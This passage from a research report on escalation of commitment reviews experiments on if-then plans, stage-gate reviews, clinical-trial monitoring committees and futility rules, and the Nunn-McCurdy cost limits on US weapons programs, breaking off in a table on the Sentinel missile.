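The feedback was invented. Participants were told that they had scored on half of the first ten screens. They then did ten more while the computer supposedly prepared a report on the first ten, and were told that they had scored on either nine of these or only one. The report then rated their performance on the first ten between "poor" and "moderate," and they could keep their strategy or change it. When they chose, they therefore had a bad report on their earlier performance and more recent feedback on whether they were improving or getting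 worse.

| What participants rehearsed | Switched when recent results were worse | Switched when recent results were better |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 32% |
| Goal only | 39% | 36% |
| Goal and plan to switch | 58% | 57% |
| Goal and plan to evaluate | 70% | 35% |

Setting the goal alone had almost no effect. People who planned to switch had about 2.5 times the odds of switching of people who rehearsed nothing (*p* = 0.04), but they switched just as readily when their results were improving as when they were getting worse. People who planned to evaluate switched twice as often when their results were getting worse as when they were improving.

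Each percentage comes from only about 23 people. The difference within the group that planned to evaluate was significant (*p* = 0.02), but the evidence that this group responded to the trend more than the others did was weaker (*p* = 0.07). The experiment shows that the plans changed behavior, but not that they improved it, because the strategies had no real effect on anyone's score, so there was no right choice and no penalty for switching.

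In an earlier pilot study by the same researchers, people who planned to switch strategies did so more often than others, although they were no more dissatisfied with their strategy. Such plans could help managers who have become attached to a project. As the valve experiment showed, these managers may play down bad news or decide that it matters less than they once thought. A plan could still lead them to change course without first changing their opinion of the project.

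Henderson and colleagues then tested the plans under time pressure. They asked 48 participants at New York University to imagine commuting to a new job by bus, train or car. Participants chose one, justified it to their boss, and read a plan either to switch or to evaluate if they got disappointing feedback about their punctuality. They then read that they had been late on five of the first ten days and seven of the next ten, and that the boss had complained. Participants rated how likely they were to change their mode of travel on a seven-point scale, and half had only 5.5 seconds to answer.

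Without time pressure, both groups averaged about 4.5. Under pressure, people with a plan to switch averaged 6.7 and people with a plan to evaluate averaged 4.1 (*d* = 1.83). The study had no group without a plan, and with 12 people in each condition, the size of the gap is very uncertain. But its direction makes sense, since evaluating a choice takes time. Henderson and colleagues suggest planning to evaluate when recent signs are a good guide to the future, and planning to switch when they aren't or when distractions are likely.

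### Committees that planned to judge as outsiders

Committees make many of the decisions about failing projects. *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups* (Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer, 2015) reports two experiments in which groups of three students acted as a city council committee funding a new kindergarten. In each of three phases, the students read about the project, discussed it and agreed on how much of the available budget to spend. The news was all good at first, then mixed. By the third phase the kindergarten had opened, but it had three problems, including oil in the sandbox.

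All 39 groups in the first experiment resolved to judge the project as neutral observers who were not responsible for earlier decisions. Eighteen planned to do this when they were "about to make an investment decision," while the other 21 adopted it as a general aim.

Groups with and without an if-then plan spent similar shares of the budget in the first phase. Those with a plan then cut their share, while the others did not. This difference in how spending changed was large by the conventions of psychology (partial η² = 0.18, the share of otherwise unexplained variation that the effect accounts for). All the groups had resolved to be neutral, so the advantage seems to come from tying that resolution to a specific moment.

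The second experiment, with 46 groups, compared the if-then plan with a simple goal of making the best decision and with no goal at all. Groups with the plan kept their spending steady as the news got worse, while groups in the other two conditions increased theirs (partial η² = 0.11, *p* = 0.043). In the last phase, groups with the plan spent less than groups with no goal (*p* = 0.039) but did not differ significantly from groups with a simple goal (*p* = 0.081).

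The kindergarten needed half of the budget to continue as planned, and no group in either experiment spent less than that. The if-then plan therefore limited extra spending but didn't lead anyone to stop. Wieber and colleagues consider that a sensible response, because nothing in the scenario suggested the project was bound to fail.

The neutral-observer plan resembles handing the project to new decision-makers, except that nobody has to leave. It also takes effect whenever a decision is due, so a committee can use it without first agreeing that a project is in trouble.

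### A plan to think harder

These plans specified what to think about or whose perspective to take. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2017) tested whether a plan simply to think carefully would be enough.

Their first experiment used a version of Staw's task with 83 participants, who split a second investment of €8 million between two divisions. Half had rehearsed the plan "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!" Participants who had this plan and received bad news gave less on average to their original choice than the other three groups combined (*d* = 0.59, *p* = 0.03).

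That comparison makes the plan look more selective than it was. Its effect after bad news did not differ reliably from its effect after good news (*p* = 0.57), and its overall effect was uncertain (*d* = 0.37, *p* = 0.098). Doerflinger and colleagues accept that the plan is better interpreted as reducing investment generally, whatever the news. In Simonson and Staw's 1992 experiment, participants who had to outline the pros and cons of each option showed no drop in commitment. There is therefore little evidence that simply thinking harder helps in this kind of task.

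The other two experiments introduced the poker game that the team later used to study responsibility. Participants played 40 rounds for real money. In the second experiment, 63 students planned either to deliberate thoroughly or to decide "quickly and spontaneously" when the situation looked unfavorable.

In the published model of the students' choices, a rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of losing reduced the odds of paying for another card by about 37 percent among those who planned to deliberate and about 28 percent among those who planned to be spontaneous. The deliberators also took longer to decide, especially in bad positions. But this doesn't show that planning to deliberate improved their play, because a plan to be spontaneous could easily make people play worse than usual.

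The third experiment added a group with no plan, only the goal of making as much money as possible. Its 102 participants were university and high school students. The researchers also changed the signal, so that people with a plan were to deliberate, or to decide spontaneously, whenever a new card appeared. The published model implies the following chances that a typical participant would pay for another card:

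| Chance of losing the round | Plan to be spontaneous | No plan | Plan to deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| 90% | 73% | 74% | 65% |

The plan to deliberate made the most difference in the worst rounds and almost none in the best, which is what an organization would want. In the later poker experiments, by contrast, handing over responsibility also led players to quit rounds worth playing.

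But the benefit was small. With a 90 percent chance of losing, a typical participant who had planned to deliberate would still pay about two times in three. Paying for the last card at those odds meant giving up 160 points for an average return of 62. Participants with the plan took only about a fifth of a second longer per decision than those without one (3.37 seconds versus 3.15).

The statistical evidence is also marginal. People who planned to deliberate responded more strongly to the odds than people who planned to be spontaneous (*p* = 0.048). Doerflinger and colleagues did not report a direct test of people who planned to deliberate against those without a plan, and their estimates suggest that this difference would not have been significant.

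Changing the signal produced a clearer result. When the plan referred to unfavorable situations, participants who planned to deliberate slowed down mainly in bad positions. When it referred to new cards, they tended to be slower throughout. People seem to have responded to the signal they had rehearsed. For an organization, "when the project looks unfavorable" is a risky signal because someone has to admit that it does, and some of the loan officers in the study of commercial lending avoided that admission. A fixed date, such as the first Monday of the quarter, is like a new card in that it doesn't depend on anyone admitting there is a problem.

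Gollwitzer, who developed the theory of implementation intentions, co-wrote all three papers. Nearly all the participants were students. The second poker experiment closely replicates the first, but replications by other teams would be more informative. Simonson and Staw's accountability results also looked convincing until other researchers carefully repeated the experiment.

### Reviews between stages of product development

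Companies that develop products have used scheduled reviews for decades. A project typically passes through phases such as concept, design, testing and launch, with a formal review, called a stage gate, between phases. At each gate, managers examine the business case, which forecasts the product's costs and sales, and decide whether to pay for the next phase. The aim is to identify bad projects before the company has invested too much in them.

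Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied how Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker, allocated money to its projects. They found that commitment to projects could escalate even under a stage-gate process, which is meant to keep early commitments small.

Early in development, uncertainty made business cases hard to disprove. For instance, nobody can show that a phone due in two years won't sell, so a review at that point has little evidence for stopping the project. Better information became available later, but projects were harder to stop by then because people had become more focused on finishing them and so less inclined to update the business case.

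When someone did revise a business case downward, the project appeared to become *less* likely to end. Klingebiel and Esser link this to the extra attention the project then received within the organization. For example, senior managers who notice a troubled project may try to rescue it. Alternatively, companies may revise business cases mainly for important projects, which would be hard to stop anyway. The researchers found the same three patterns at a second company.

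This evidence shows that companies can hold reviews on schedule and still escalate. It doesn't show that gates make escalation worse, because that would require a comparison with similar projects that had no gates. Without gates, the same companies might have stopped even fewer projects.

Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, compared firms that drop projects during development with firms that don't. The firms that dropped projects ran more projects, in more varied areas. They tended to make funding decisions in sequence, employ dedicated portfolio managers, and reward people for abandoning projects efficiently.

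A firm with many projects can more easily see what else it could do with the money and staff. The value of the best other use of these resources is *A* in the formula for when to continue. When managers review a single project, they may treat *A* as zero because nobody in the room is asking for the engineers. A portfolio manager with three understaffed projects will know that the engineers are needed elsewhere. The comparison can't establish cause and effect, since a firm with more projects also has more weak ones to drop. But it suggests that a gate may work better when staff have other work to move to and nobody loses a bonus for stopping a project.

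The share of projects that end at gates is not enough to judge a review system. If 5 in 100 end there, the reviews may be failing to stop bad projects, or teams may be withdrawing their weakest projects beforehand. If 40 in 100 end there, the company may be avoiding a lot of waste or stopping many projects that should have continued.

*Get fat fast* examines the danger of wrongly stopping projects when teams usually underestimate the workload at the start. Suppose a team expects ten months of work and discovers during the first phase that it needs 14. At the first gate review, the project is projected to run 40 percent over plan, but so would most projects of its kind, and the product may still be well worth developing. If the company compares each project with its own original plan, it will penalize the team for an error that nearly every team makes. It could instead compare the project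 with similar ones at the same stage.

### When projects continue by default

In many reviews, a project continues unless someone moves to stop it. This default seems to favor continuing, and an obvious remedy is to reverse it, so that funding ends unless the committee votes to renew it.

An experimental finding complicates that advice. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, varied whether the wording of a decision presented continuing or stopping as the active choice. People escalated more when continuing was presented as the action (*d* = 0.37). With an effect of that size, a random person from that group would be more inclined to continue than a random person from the other group about 60 percent of the time. The proposed explanation is that bad news makes people want to act, whichever option is presented as the action.

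If a project continues by default, stopping it is the action, so a committee that has just heard bad news should feel some pull toward stopping. If the project instead ends unless the committee votes to renew it, continuing is the action. Based on this finding alone, requiring a renewal vote could slightly increase escalation.

But the finding concerns people already facing a decision. With automatic renewal, the greater danger is that nobody makes one. The default also determines what happens when a committee is divided or runs out of time, however the options are worded. It therefore still seems sensible to let funding lapse unless the committee renews it, while presenting stopping as an action the committee would take. The agenda could offer a choice between approving the next phase and carrying out a closure plan, with a date and new assignments for the staff. This combination is an inference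 from the experiments, which did not test it.

### Choosing between an automatic stop and a review

Automatically stopping a project when it reaches a warning level prevents people from talking themselves into continuing, but it also ends sound projects that have had a bad quarter. Whether an automatic stop or a review is better depends on how reliable the warning is, how well the reviewers judge, and how harmful it would be to end a sound project or continue a failing one.

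Suppose 100 products reach the warning level, of which 60 are failing and 40 are sound. Each failing product left running loses $1 million, and each sound product that survives earns $1 million. An automatic rule stops them all, for a total of zero. The alternative is a committee, whose results could vary widely:

| Committee's performance | Loss per failing product left running | Total losses | Total earnings | Result compared with an automatic stop |
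|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 70% of failing products, keeps 75% of sound ones | $1 million | $18 million | $30 million | $12 million better |
| Stops 40% of failing products, keeps 75% of sound ones | $1 million | $36 million | $30 million | $6 million worse |
| Stops 70% of failing products, keeps 75% of sound ones | $3 million | $54 million | $30 million | $24 million worse |

Let *q* be the share of flagged projects that are failing, *m* the share of failing projects that reviewers continue, and *k* the share of sound projects that they continue. Let *L* be the loss from continuing a failing project and *G* the gain from continuing a sound one. A review beats an automatic stop when (1 − *q*)*kG* is greater than *qmL*, before counting the cost of the review.

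The experiments on if-then plans are mainly relevant to *m* and *k*. Planning to evaluate might help reviewers distinguish bad projects from good ones, but the poker results suggest that *m* would stay high, and it would probably be higher still if the reviewers had a stake in the project. An automatic stop therefore makes most sense when the warning is accurate and a missed failure could do serious harm, or when reviewers would have to decide in a hurry. A review makes more sense when the measure is noisy, mistakes are easy to reverse, and the reviewers have no stake in the project.

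An organization can also combine the two by suspending a project automatically and then reviewing it. This limits further damage during the review and lets a sound project resume. It suits projects that can restart cheaply, which rules out many product lines and construction sites. It also makes restarting the active choice, so Feldman and Wong's finding suggests that reviewers may be a little too eager to restart. The organization could counter that by requiring new evidence first. Interim analyses in clinical trials combine the two differently, with a committee reviewing the accumulating results against statistical boundaries that the researchers set in advance.

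## Stopping rules and independent committees in clinical trials

Large clinical trials can run for years, and the organization paying for one usually hopes the treatment will work. Medicine has a well-established way to decide whether such a trial should continue. Before the trial starts, its planners decide when a group of outsiders will review the accumulating results and, ideally, which results would justify stopping. This arrangement combines preset limits and review points with giving outsiders part of the decision, and some trials have used it since the early 1960s.

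### What the committee sees and the sponsor does not

A typical large trial randomly assigns patients to the new treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors know who got which. A data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts, can compare the two groups' results while the trial is running. The sponsor (the company or public body responsible for the trial) normally can't.

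The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), describes how these committees should work. The sponsor usually appoints the members, who include clinicians and a statistician. They should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor apart from a fee for serving. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views about the treatment, much as a company might screen possible successors.

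Many committee meetings begin with an open session, where the sponsor can discuss matters such as recruitment and missing data. The sponsor then leaves, and in the closed session only the members and the statistician who prepared the figures see how the treatment groups compare. Afterwards the committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change, suspend or stop the trial. Some trials restrict information further. In *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, a trial of stopping antibiotics in patients with viral infections, the steering committee receives only the advice on whether to continue, not the results behind it.

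The FDA favors this secrecy because a sponsor who knew the interim results might change how it ran or analyzed the trial. Secrecy could also limit escalation, because a sponsor who hasn't seen the results can't reinterpret them before the committee has formed its view. In the valve experiment, managers who knew the bad news could play it down or decide that it mattered less.

The sponsor still makes the final decision, so a trial doesn't automatically stop when it reaches its stopping limit. US rules don't require a committee for most trials. In a Dutch cancer trial described in *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC*, the steering committee can reject the monitoring committee's advice, but it has to tell the ethics committee when it does. Other organizations could easily copy this rule, since it makes overriding the advice more awkward without taking the decision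 away from anyone.

### Why repeated looks need stricter limits

Researchers conventionally call a difference between two treatments statistically significant if a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time when the treatments are equally good. That figure assumes a single test. Repeated tests raise the chance of a false alarm, as they did with the quarterly estimates of market share. Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives the size of the problem for equally spaced looks:

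| Number of looks, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five independent tests would give a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is lower for five looks at the same trial because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. But the chance rises with each further look, and someone who never stopped looking would eventually get a false alarm.

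One solution is to use the same stricter level every time. With five looks, a level of about 1.6 percent at each keeps the overall chance at 5 percent. Another is the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which is very strict early in the trial and close to the usual level at the end. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol for a trial of when to start dialysis in intensive care, gives a worked example with three looks:

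| Deaths so far | Level required for significance |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.15% |
| 180 | 1.81% |
| 270 (final analysis) | 4.37% |

This protection only slightly increased the number of patients the trial needed, from 546 with a single analysis to 560, before allowing for dropouts.

Early results deserve more suspicion than final ones because they are less precise. With a third of the data, the typical error in the estimated difference is about 1.7 times as large as at the end. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, warns that an unplanned early look may catch the data at "a random extreme."

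These boundaries mainly guard against declaring too soon that a treatment works. The FDA notes that committees usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm. They accept more false stops to protect patients. A company that checks an AI service's error rate every day faces the same choice. Requiring strong evidence to stop early prevents false stops but leaves a harmful service in use for longer.

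### Stopping because success has become unlikely

Sponsors can also stop a trial for futility, when it is very unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. This is the closest medical equivalent to abandoning a failing project. Statisticians often measure futility with conditional power, the chance that the completed trial will produce a statistically significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come.

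In its one-sided form, the formula is:

Conditional power = 1 − Φ[(*c* − *Z*√*t* − *D*(1 − *t*)) / √(1 − *t*)]

Here *t* is the share of the planned data already collected, and *Z* is the test statistic so far, which is zero if the groups are doing equally well. The trial succeeds if the final statistic exceeds *c*, usually 1.96. *D* is the average final statistic a full trial would produce if the assumed treatment effect were correct. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

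Suppose the planners gave a trial a 90 percent chance of detecting the benefit they hoped for, which makes *D* equal to 3.24. Halfway through, *Z* is only 0.5, so the benefit so far is about 22 percent of what they hoped for. Conditional power depends heavily on what they now assume about the second half:

| Assumed benefit in the second half | *D* | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|
| As large as originally hoped | 3.24 | 51% |
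| The same as in the first half | 0.71 | 4% |
| None | 0 | 1% |

Planners commonly set the threshold for stopping at 10 to 15 percent. In this example, an optimist could accept the threshold and all the data so far and still conclude that the trial should continue. A futility rule therefore needs to fix both the threshold and the assumption in advance, so that people attached to the project can't choose an assumption that keeps it going.

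A trial's estimated chance of success can depend on the assumption used for its remaining results. In *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early for reasons of futility*, Walter, Han and colleagues (2020) examined 52 such trials and calculated conditional power, the chance of success given the data so far, for 25 of them. If the trend so far had continued, 23 of the 25 would have had less than a 15 percent chance of success. Under the planners' original assumption, only 8 did, and 6 had a better than even chance.

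Thirty of the 52 trial reports gave no preset criterion for stopping. Some of those trials may have had an unpublished one, but researchers who worked from the original protocols found much the same in an earlier survey cited by Walter and colleagues. Of the 894 trials in that survey, 46 stopped early for benefit or futility, and 37 of those stops did not follow a formal interim analysis or stopping rule. In practice, decisions to stop trials seem to depend much more on people's judgment than the statistical theory would suggest.

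### The aducanumab trials

Biogen's experience with aducanumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a futility rule has led to the wrong decision. The company ran two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which enrolled 3,285 patients in total. Patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo every four weeks. The main measure was how much they declined over 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory, judgment and everyday functioning.

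Biogen planned a futility analysis of its two trials using data from about the first half of the patients. The preset rule was to stop if conditional power, the forecast chance of success given the data so far, was below 20 percent in both trials. The forecasts used pooled data from the two. The results met this rule, and Biogen ended both trials in March 2019.

Patients had continued to attend visits while the analysis was under way, so Biogen soon had more data. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* recounts that the company then announced that the forecast had been wrong. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined by 1.35 points and those on placebo by 1.74, a difference of 0.39 (95 percent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.69). In ENGAGE, the high-dose group did very slightly worse than the placebo group.

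The stop was arguably an error because the forecast relied on two assumptions that did not hold in the fuller data. Biogen's statisticians had assumed that the drug would work about equally well in both trials and that its effect would not change much as the trials went on. Because they had pooled the trials, ENGAGE's poor results lowered the forecast for EMERGE. If they had forecast each trial from its own data, EMERGE might have continued.

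Pooling two identical trials was still a sensible plan, and it looked like a mistake only after one of them had favored the drug. A simple average of the two high-dose results gives a benefit of about 0.18 points, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. Anyone who relies on EMERGE alone needs a good reason to discount ENGAGE, and by the time people could choose between the trials, they already knew that EMERGE was the favorable one.

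The FDA's own reviewers disagreed about the EMERGE trial. According to *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space*, the clinical review described the effect as "robust," while the statistical review questioned whether EMERGE still counted as an adequate and well-controlled trial. In November 2020 the agency asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE, together with the other studies, could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain, as NeurologyLive reported in *Aducanumab approval not recommended by FDA advisory committee*. The statisticians had no slot to present their review at that meeting, but Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports that the advisers had read it and found it convincing.

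Public Citizen (2020), a consumer advocacy group, complained that FDA staff had worked so closely with Biogen that they were no longer independent. The agency and the company had together written a briefing document for the advisers. If the criticism is fair, the people judging the project shared responsibility for it, much like a successor who has approved another round of funding.

The FDA nevertheless gave the drug accelerated approval in June 2021, against the advice of its statistics office, as Emerson (2022) describes in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease*. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug while it gathers evidence that patients benefit. Biogen never produced that evidence. It gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, which it had planned for 1,512 patients.

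So nobody knows whether the 2019 decision was a false stop. Later results for similar drugs make a small benefit more plausible. *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2026 analysis of six comparisons, found that these antibodies reduced decline by an average of 0.42 points on the same scale. But the results varied widely between drugs, and the average includes both aducanumab trials.

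Stopping the trials also left researchers without much of the evidence that could have settled the question, because only 55 percent of the patients completed them. This is another reason to pause a project before ending it, when practical.

### How often sponsors take the advice

The most useful figures on compliance come from *Data and Safety Monitoring Boards in NIH Clinical Trials* (2013), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits US federal health agencies. The office obtained records of 399 closed committee meetings from 39 large trials that were funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and finished in 2009 or 2010. The committees recommended stopping seven trials, and all seven ended.

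Seven cases are too few to establish a rate. If sponsors rejected such advice a third of the time, seven acceptances in a row would still occur about 6 percent of the time. Three of the seven were fairly easy decisions, because the trials couldn't recruit enough patients to produce a useful result. In the other four, the committees had concluded that the treatment didn't work. The NIH is also a public funder, with less to lose from a failed drug than a company whose future depends on it.

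The committees were also not always fully independent or informed. Staff from nine of the ten NIH institutes involved attended closed meetings, so some of the agreement could reflect the funder's influence on the advice. In 14 of the 39 trials, the committee reviewed only masked data. Its members didn't know which patients were receiving which treatment, so they may have been unable to tell whether a treatment was helping or harming people.

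In Walter and colleagues' survey of 52 stopped trials, investigators stopped 30 on a committee's advice, and the reports of another 15 didn't explain who decided. The survey can't show how often sponsors reject a committee's advice to stop, because it didn't include trials that continued.

Argos Therapeutics continued a trial after its independent committee recommended stopping it for futility. The company was testing a personalized vaccine for advanced kidney cancer, given alongside standard treatment. At a planned analysis in February 2017, after about three-quarters of the expected deaths, estimated median survival was 27.7 months with the vaccine and 32.4 months without it. The FDA agreed to let the trial continue, according to BioCentury's *FDA agrees with Argos' decision to continue Phase III of rocapuldencel-T* (2017).

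The investigators argued that it was too early to judge. *Therapeutic Vaccines for Genitourinary Malignancies* notes that they had followed the typical patient for only 20 months and that more than half the patients in each group were still alive. Argos reported that among the first 154 patients enrolled, median survival was 30.1 months with the vaccine and 22.2 without it. The company chose that subgroup after the disappointing result, so the comparison is weak evidence. If the vaccine looked better among the early patients but no better overall, it must have looked worse among the later ones.

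*Cancer Vaccines for Genitourinary Tumors* reports that the vaccine did not improve survival. Argos's decision to continue the trial looks like escalation, but it may have been reasonable. Argos had already enrolled all the patients, so the remaining cost was lower than it would have been earlier, and even a small chance of success might have justified waiting. Biogen also argued that a futility analysis had come too early to show what its drug could do, and Biogen may have been right.

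### The missing comparison group

Comparing trials with and without committees is not a fair way to measure how much escalation the committees prevent. In *Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov*, 46 percent of the trials that ended early reported having a committee, compared with 38 percent of those that ran to completion. But committees were also more common in larger trials and multi-site trials. The FDA strongly recommends them when patients are at risk of death or serious illness, so trials with committees probably have more reasons to stop.

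The existing evidence shows that independent committees are workable and that sponsors often accept their unwelcome advice, but not how many sponsors would have stopped their trials anyway. Assigning committees to trials at random would answer that question, though it would be hard to justify leaving patients in a dangerous trial without one.

In *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials*, Sully, Julious and Nicholl (2014) simulated adding a single futility analysis to each of 33 completed British trials. According to Walter and colleagues, a threshold of 30 percent conditional power could have correctly stopped 10 of them, all of which had continued and ended with negative results. The simulation assumes that everyone obeys the rule, so it estimates how much waste a rule could prevent but doesn't test whether people attached to a trial would agree to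 stop. Some of those 10 trials may also have been worth finishing, because a precise negative result can rule out a useful benefit and spare later patients a treatment that doesn't work.

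## Cost limits written into law for US weapons programmes

US law limits how far the costs of an expensive weapons program can grow. A program that goes far enough over the limit must end unless the secretary of defense certifies that it should continue. Congress sets the limit from outside the department that wants the weapon, but the head of that department can waive it, whereas the people who advise on stopping a clinical trial are usually outsiders.

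The law is named after Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy, who led its passage in the early 1980s after large cost overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile. *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that the law began only as a reporting rule. McCurdy expected that the prospect of bad publicity would make senior officials ask whether a program was worth its new price. Senator John Tower objected that reporting an overrun afterwards was like "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off."

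### How a program breaches the limit

The law applies only to the largest programs, broadly those that will cost more than about $525 million to develop or $3.1 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars. For each one, the Defense Department records a baseline that includes the planned cost per unit. Officials calculate one unit cost that includes development and construction, and another that covers only buying the weapons. A breach occurs when either figure, adjusted for inflation, rises too far.

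| Type of breach | Increase over the current baseline | Increase over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

Unit cost is an imperfect warning sign because it can rise while total spending falls. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gives an example in *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011). The Army decided it needed 6,264 Excalibur artillery shells instead of 30,000. The program's total cost fell by 36 percent, but its unit cost rose by nearly 200 percent because the development cost was spread over fewer shells.

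The measure also includes sunk costs. Suppose two programs each planned to deliver 100 aircraft for $10 billion, and each now expects to spend $13 billion. Both are in critical breach because they are 30 percent over their baselines. But if the first has spent $1 billion and the second $11 billion, finishing costs $120 million per aircraft in the first program and $20 million in the second. Both original estimates were wrong, but the case for stopping the first program is far stronger.

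This problem is common, because 20 of the 37 breaches that the department reported from 2007 to 2015 came after production had begun.

### From a breach to a decision

The procedure has four main steps:

1. The program manager reports unit costs every quarter, and immediately if there is good reason to suspect a breach.
2. The senior purchasing official in the Army, Navy or Air Force decides whether a breach has occurred. If it has, Congress must receive written notice within 45 days of the end of the quarter, or of the manager's report if that came mid-quarter. A significant breach requires little more than this.
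3. After a critical breach, the secretary of defense must identify the cause. The secretary must also estimate the cost of finishing the program as planned, finishing a modified version, and using an alternative.
4. The secretary must then end the program or send Congress a certification, within 60 days of the due date for a detailed cost report.

Under the U.S. Code, the secretary must certify that the program is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would be good enough, and that it matters more than the programs that will lose money to pay for it. The secretary must also certify that the program's managers can control costs and that the department's director of cost assessment considers the new estimates reasonable. The whole process can take 255 days from the first suspicion of a breach.

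Congress added the presumption of termination in 2009, partly because members were concerned that programs with chronic overruns kept going. The presumption is still in the 2026 releases of the U.S. Code, under *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold*, although that year's defense act made broad changes to how the department buys weapons. In December 2024, Congress made the main recent change to the procedure, extending it to highly classified programs that have reached the engineering phase.

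If the secretary certifies a program instead of terminating it, the secretary must restructure it to address the cause of the overrun, hold regular reviews, and withdraw its latest milestone approval, the formal permission to enter a phase such as engineering or production. Managers then need a new approval before they sign or extend contracts. The official who grants approvals can make exceptions for contracts that the restructuring needs, so a program can keep spending money after losing its approval. A program can also keep its approval if the breach came mainly from a change in the size of the order that was unrelated to cost, delay or poor performance.

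### Resetting the baseline

At first, the department compared costs only with the current baseline, which it could revise. A program whose costs rose steadily could therefore avoid a breach if officials revised the baseline often enough. The table shows a hypothetical program that started with a unit cost of $100 million and whose managers revised the baseline after every increase.

| New unit cost | Increase since the last reset | Increase since the original baseline | Breach of the original-baseline test |
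|---|---|---|---|
| $114 million | 14% | 14% | None |
| $130 million | 14% | 30% | Significant |
| $148 million | 14% | 48% | Significant |
| $168 million | 14% | 68% | Critical |

Under the old rule, this program would never have breached the cost limit, even though its cost rose 68 percent. Congress closed this gap by adding the test against the original baseline in its defense act for 2006. The department can revise that baseline only after a critical breach. In the first set of cost reports under the new rule, 13 of the 17 breaches were against the original baseline.

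The fix is limited because a program certified after a critical breach can get a new original baseline, and later cost increases are measured from there. Some analysts told Congress's researchers that managers may also have other ways to avoid reporting a breach, much as some loan officers avoided downgrades that would have brought in their superiors.

Even an honest baseline can be too low. GAO found in 2008 that programs often underestimate development costs at the start, in some cases by 30 to 40 percent. A program is therefore likely to breach a limit of 25 percent over such an estimate through ordinary optimism as well as through unusual failure. The limit is useful for exposing bad estimates, but a secretary who sees many breaches caused by optimism may come to treat certification as routine.

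### How many programs end

GAO counted 74 breaches from 1997 to 2009, 39 of them critical. They occurred in 47 of the 134 major programs in that period, or about a third. Eighteen programs breached more than once, including a missile-warning satellite program that breached four times.

The department declined to recertify only two of the 47 programs, the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter and a Navy missile defense system. It also ended five others, among them the Comanche helicopter, but GAO could not tell whether the breaches were the reason. So between 4 and 15 percent of the breaching programs ended because of a breach. The share would be higher among programs with critical breaches, since a significant breach doesn't put a program at risk of termination under the law. Most of these cases predate the 2009 presumption, so they are weak evidence of how well it works.

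Breaches later became less frequent. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports 24 breaches in the ten years from 2012, half of them critical. That is an average of 2.4 a year, compared with 5.7 in GAO's period. The new test inflated the earlier average by exposing old overruns all at once, but that average is still about 4.8 if 2005 is excluded.

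This fall is the best evidence that the law deters overruns. Managers who expect to lose their milestone approval after a breach have a reason to start with realistic estimates and control costs. But the department also had tighter budgets and started fewer programs in those years, and it had already cancelled or cut back some troubled ones. Better cost estimating may also have contributed, possibly because of a separate part of the 2009 law.

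Without a comparison group, the record can't separate these explanations. The law covers all the largest programs, and the smaller ones differ in too many ways to show what would have happened without it. The low number of terminations could mean that secretaries waived the limit for programs they should have ended, or that most of the programs were still worth finishing. A researcher could compare programs just below the 25 percent threshold with programs just above it, which should be similar in most other respects. If many more of those just above it ended, the law would be the likely cause, provided managers hadn't adjusted their estimates to stay below the threshold.

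The timing of breaches suggests that new leaders matter as well. The department reported none in 2000 and 11 in 2001, when a new administration took office and began to fund several programs based on higher, independent estimates. Breaches also rose from four to eight in 2009, after the next change of party. New bank executives similarly set aside more for bad loans. But the department skipped its main annual cost reports during both transitions, so some of these breaches may have been reported late.

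### The Sentinel missile

Northrop Grumman is developing the Sentinel nuclear missile to replace the Minuteman III, which has been in service since 1970. The Air Force plans to buy 659 missiles, including 25 for development and testing, and keep 400 deployed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Air Force told Congress in January 2024 that the cost per missile had risen by at least 37 percent, from $118 million to $162 million, which was a critical breach.

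After the review that followed, the department put the cost of a modified version of the program at $141 billion, compared with an original cost of $78 billion for the whole program (The Washington Times, 2026). Leaving the plans unchanged would have cost nearly $160 billion, according to Defense-Aerospace's *GAO report shows Minuteman III may remain in service until 2050*.

| Estimate | Cost per missile | Whole program |
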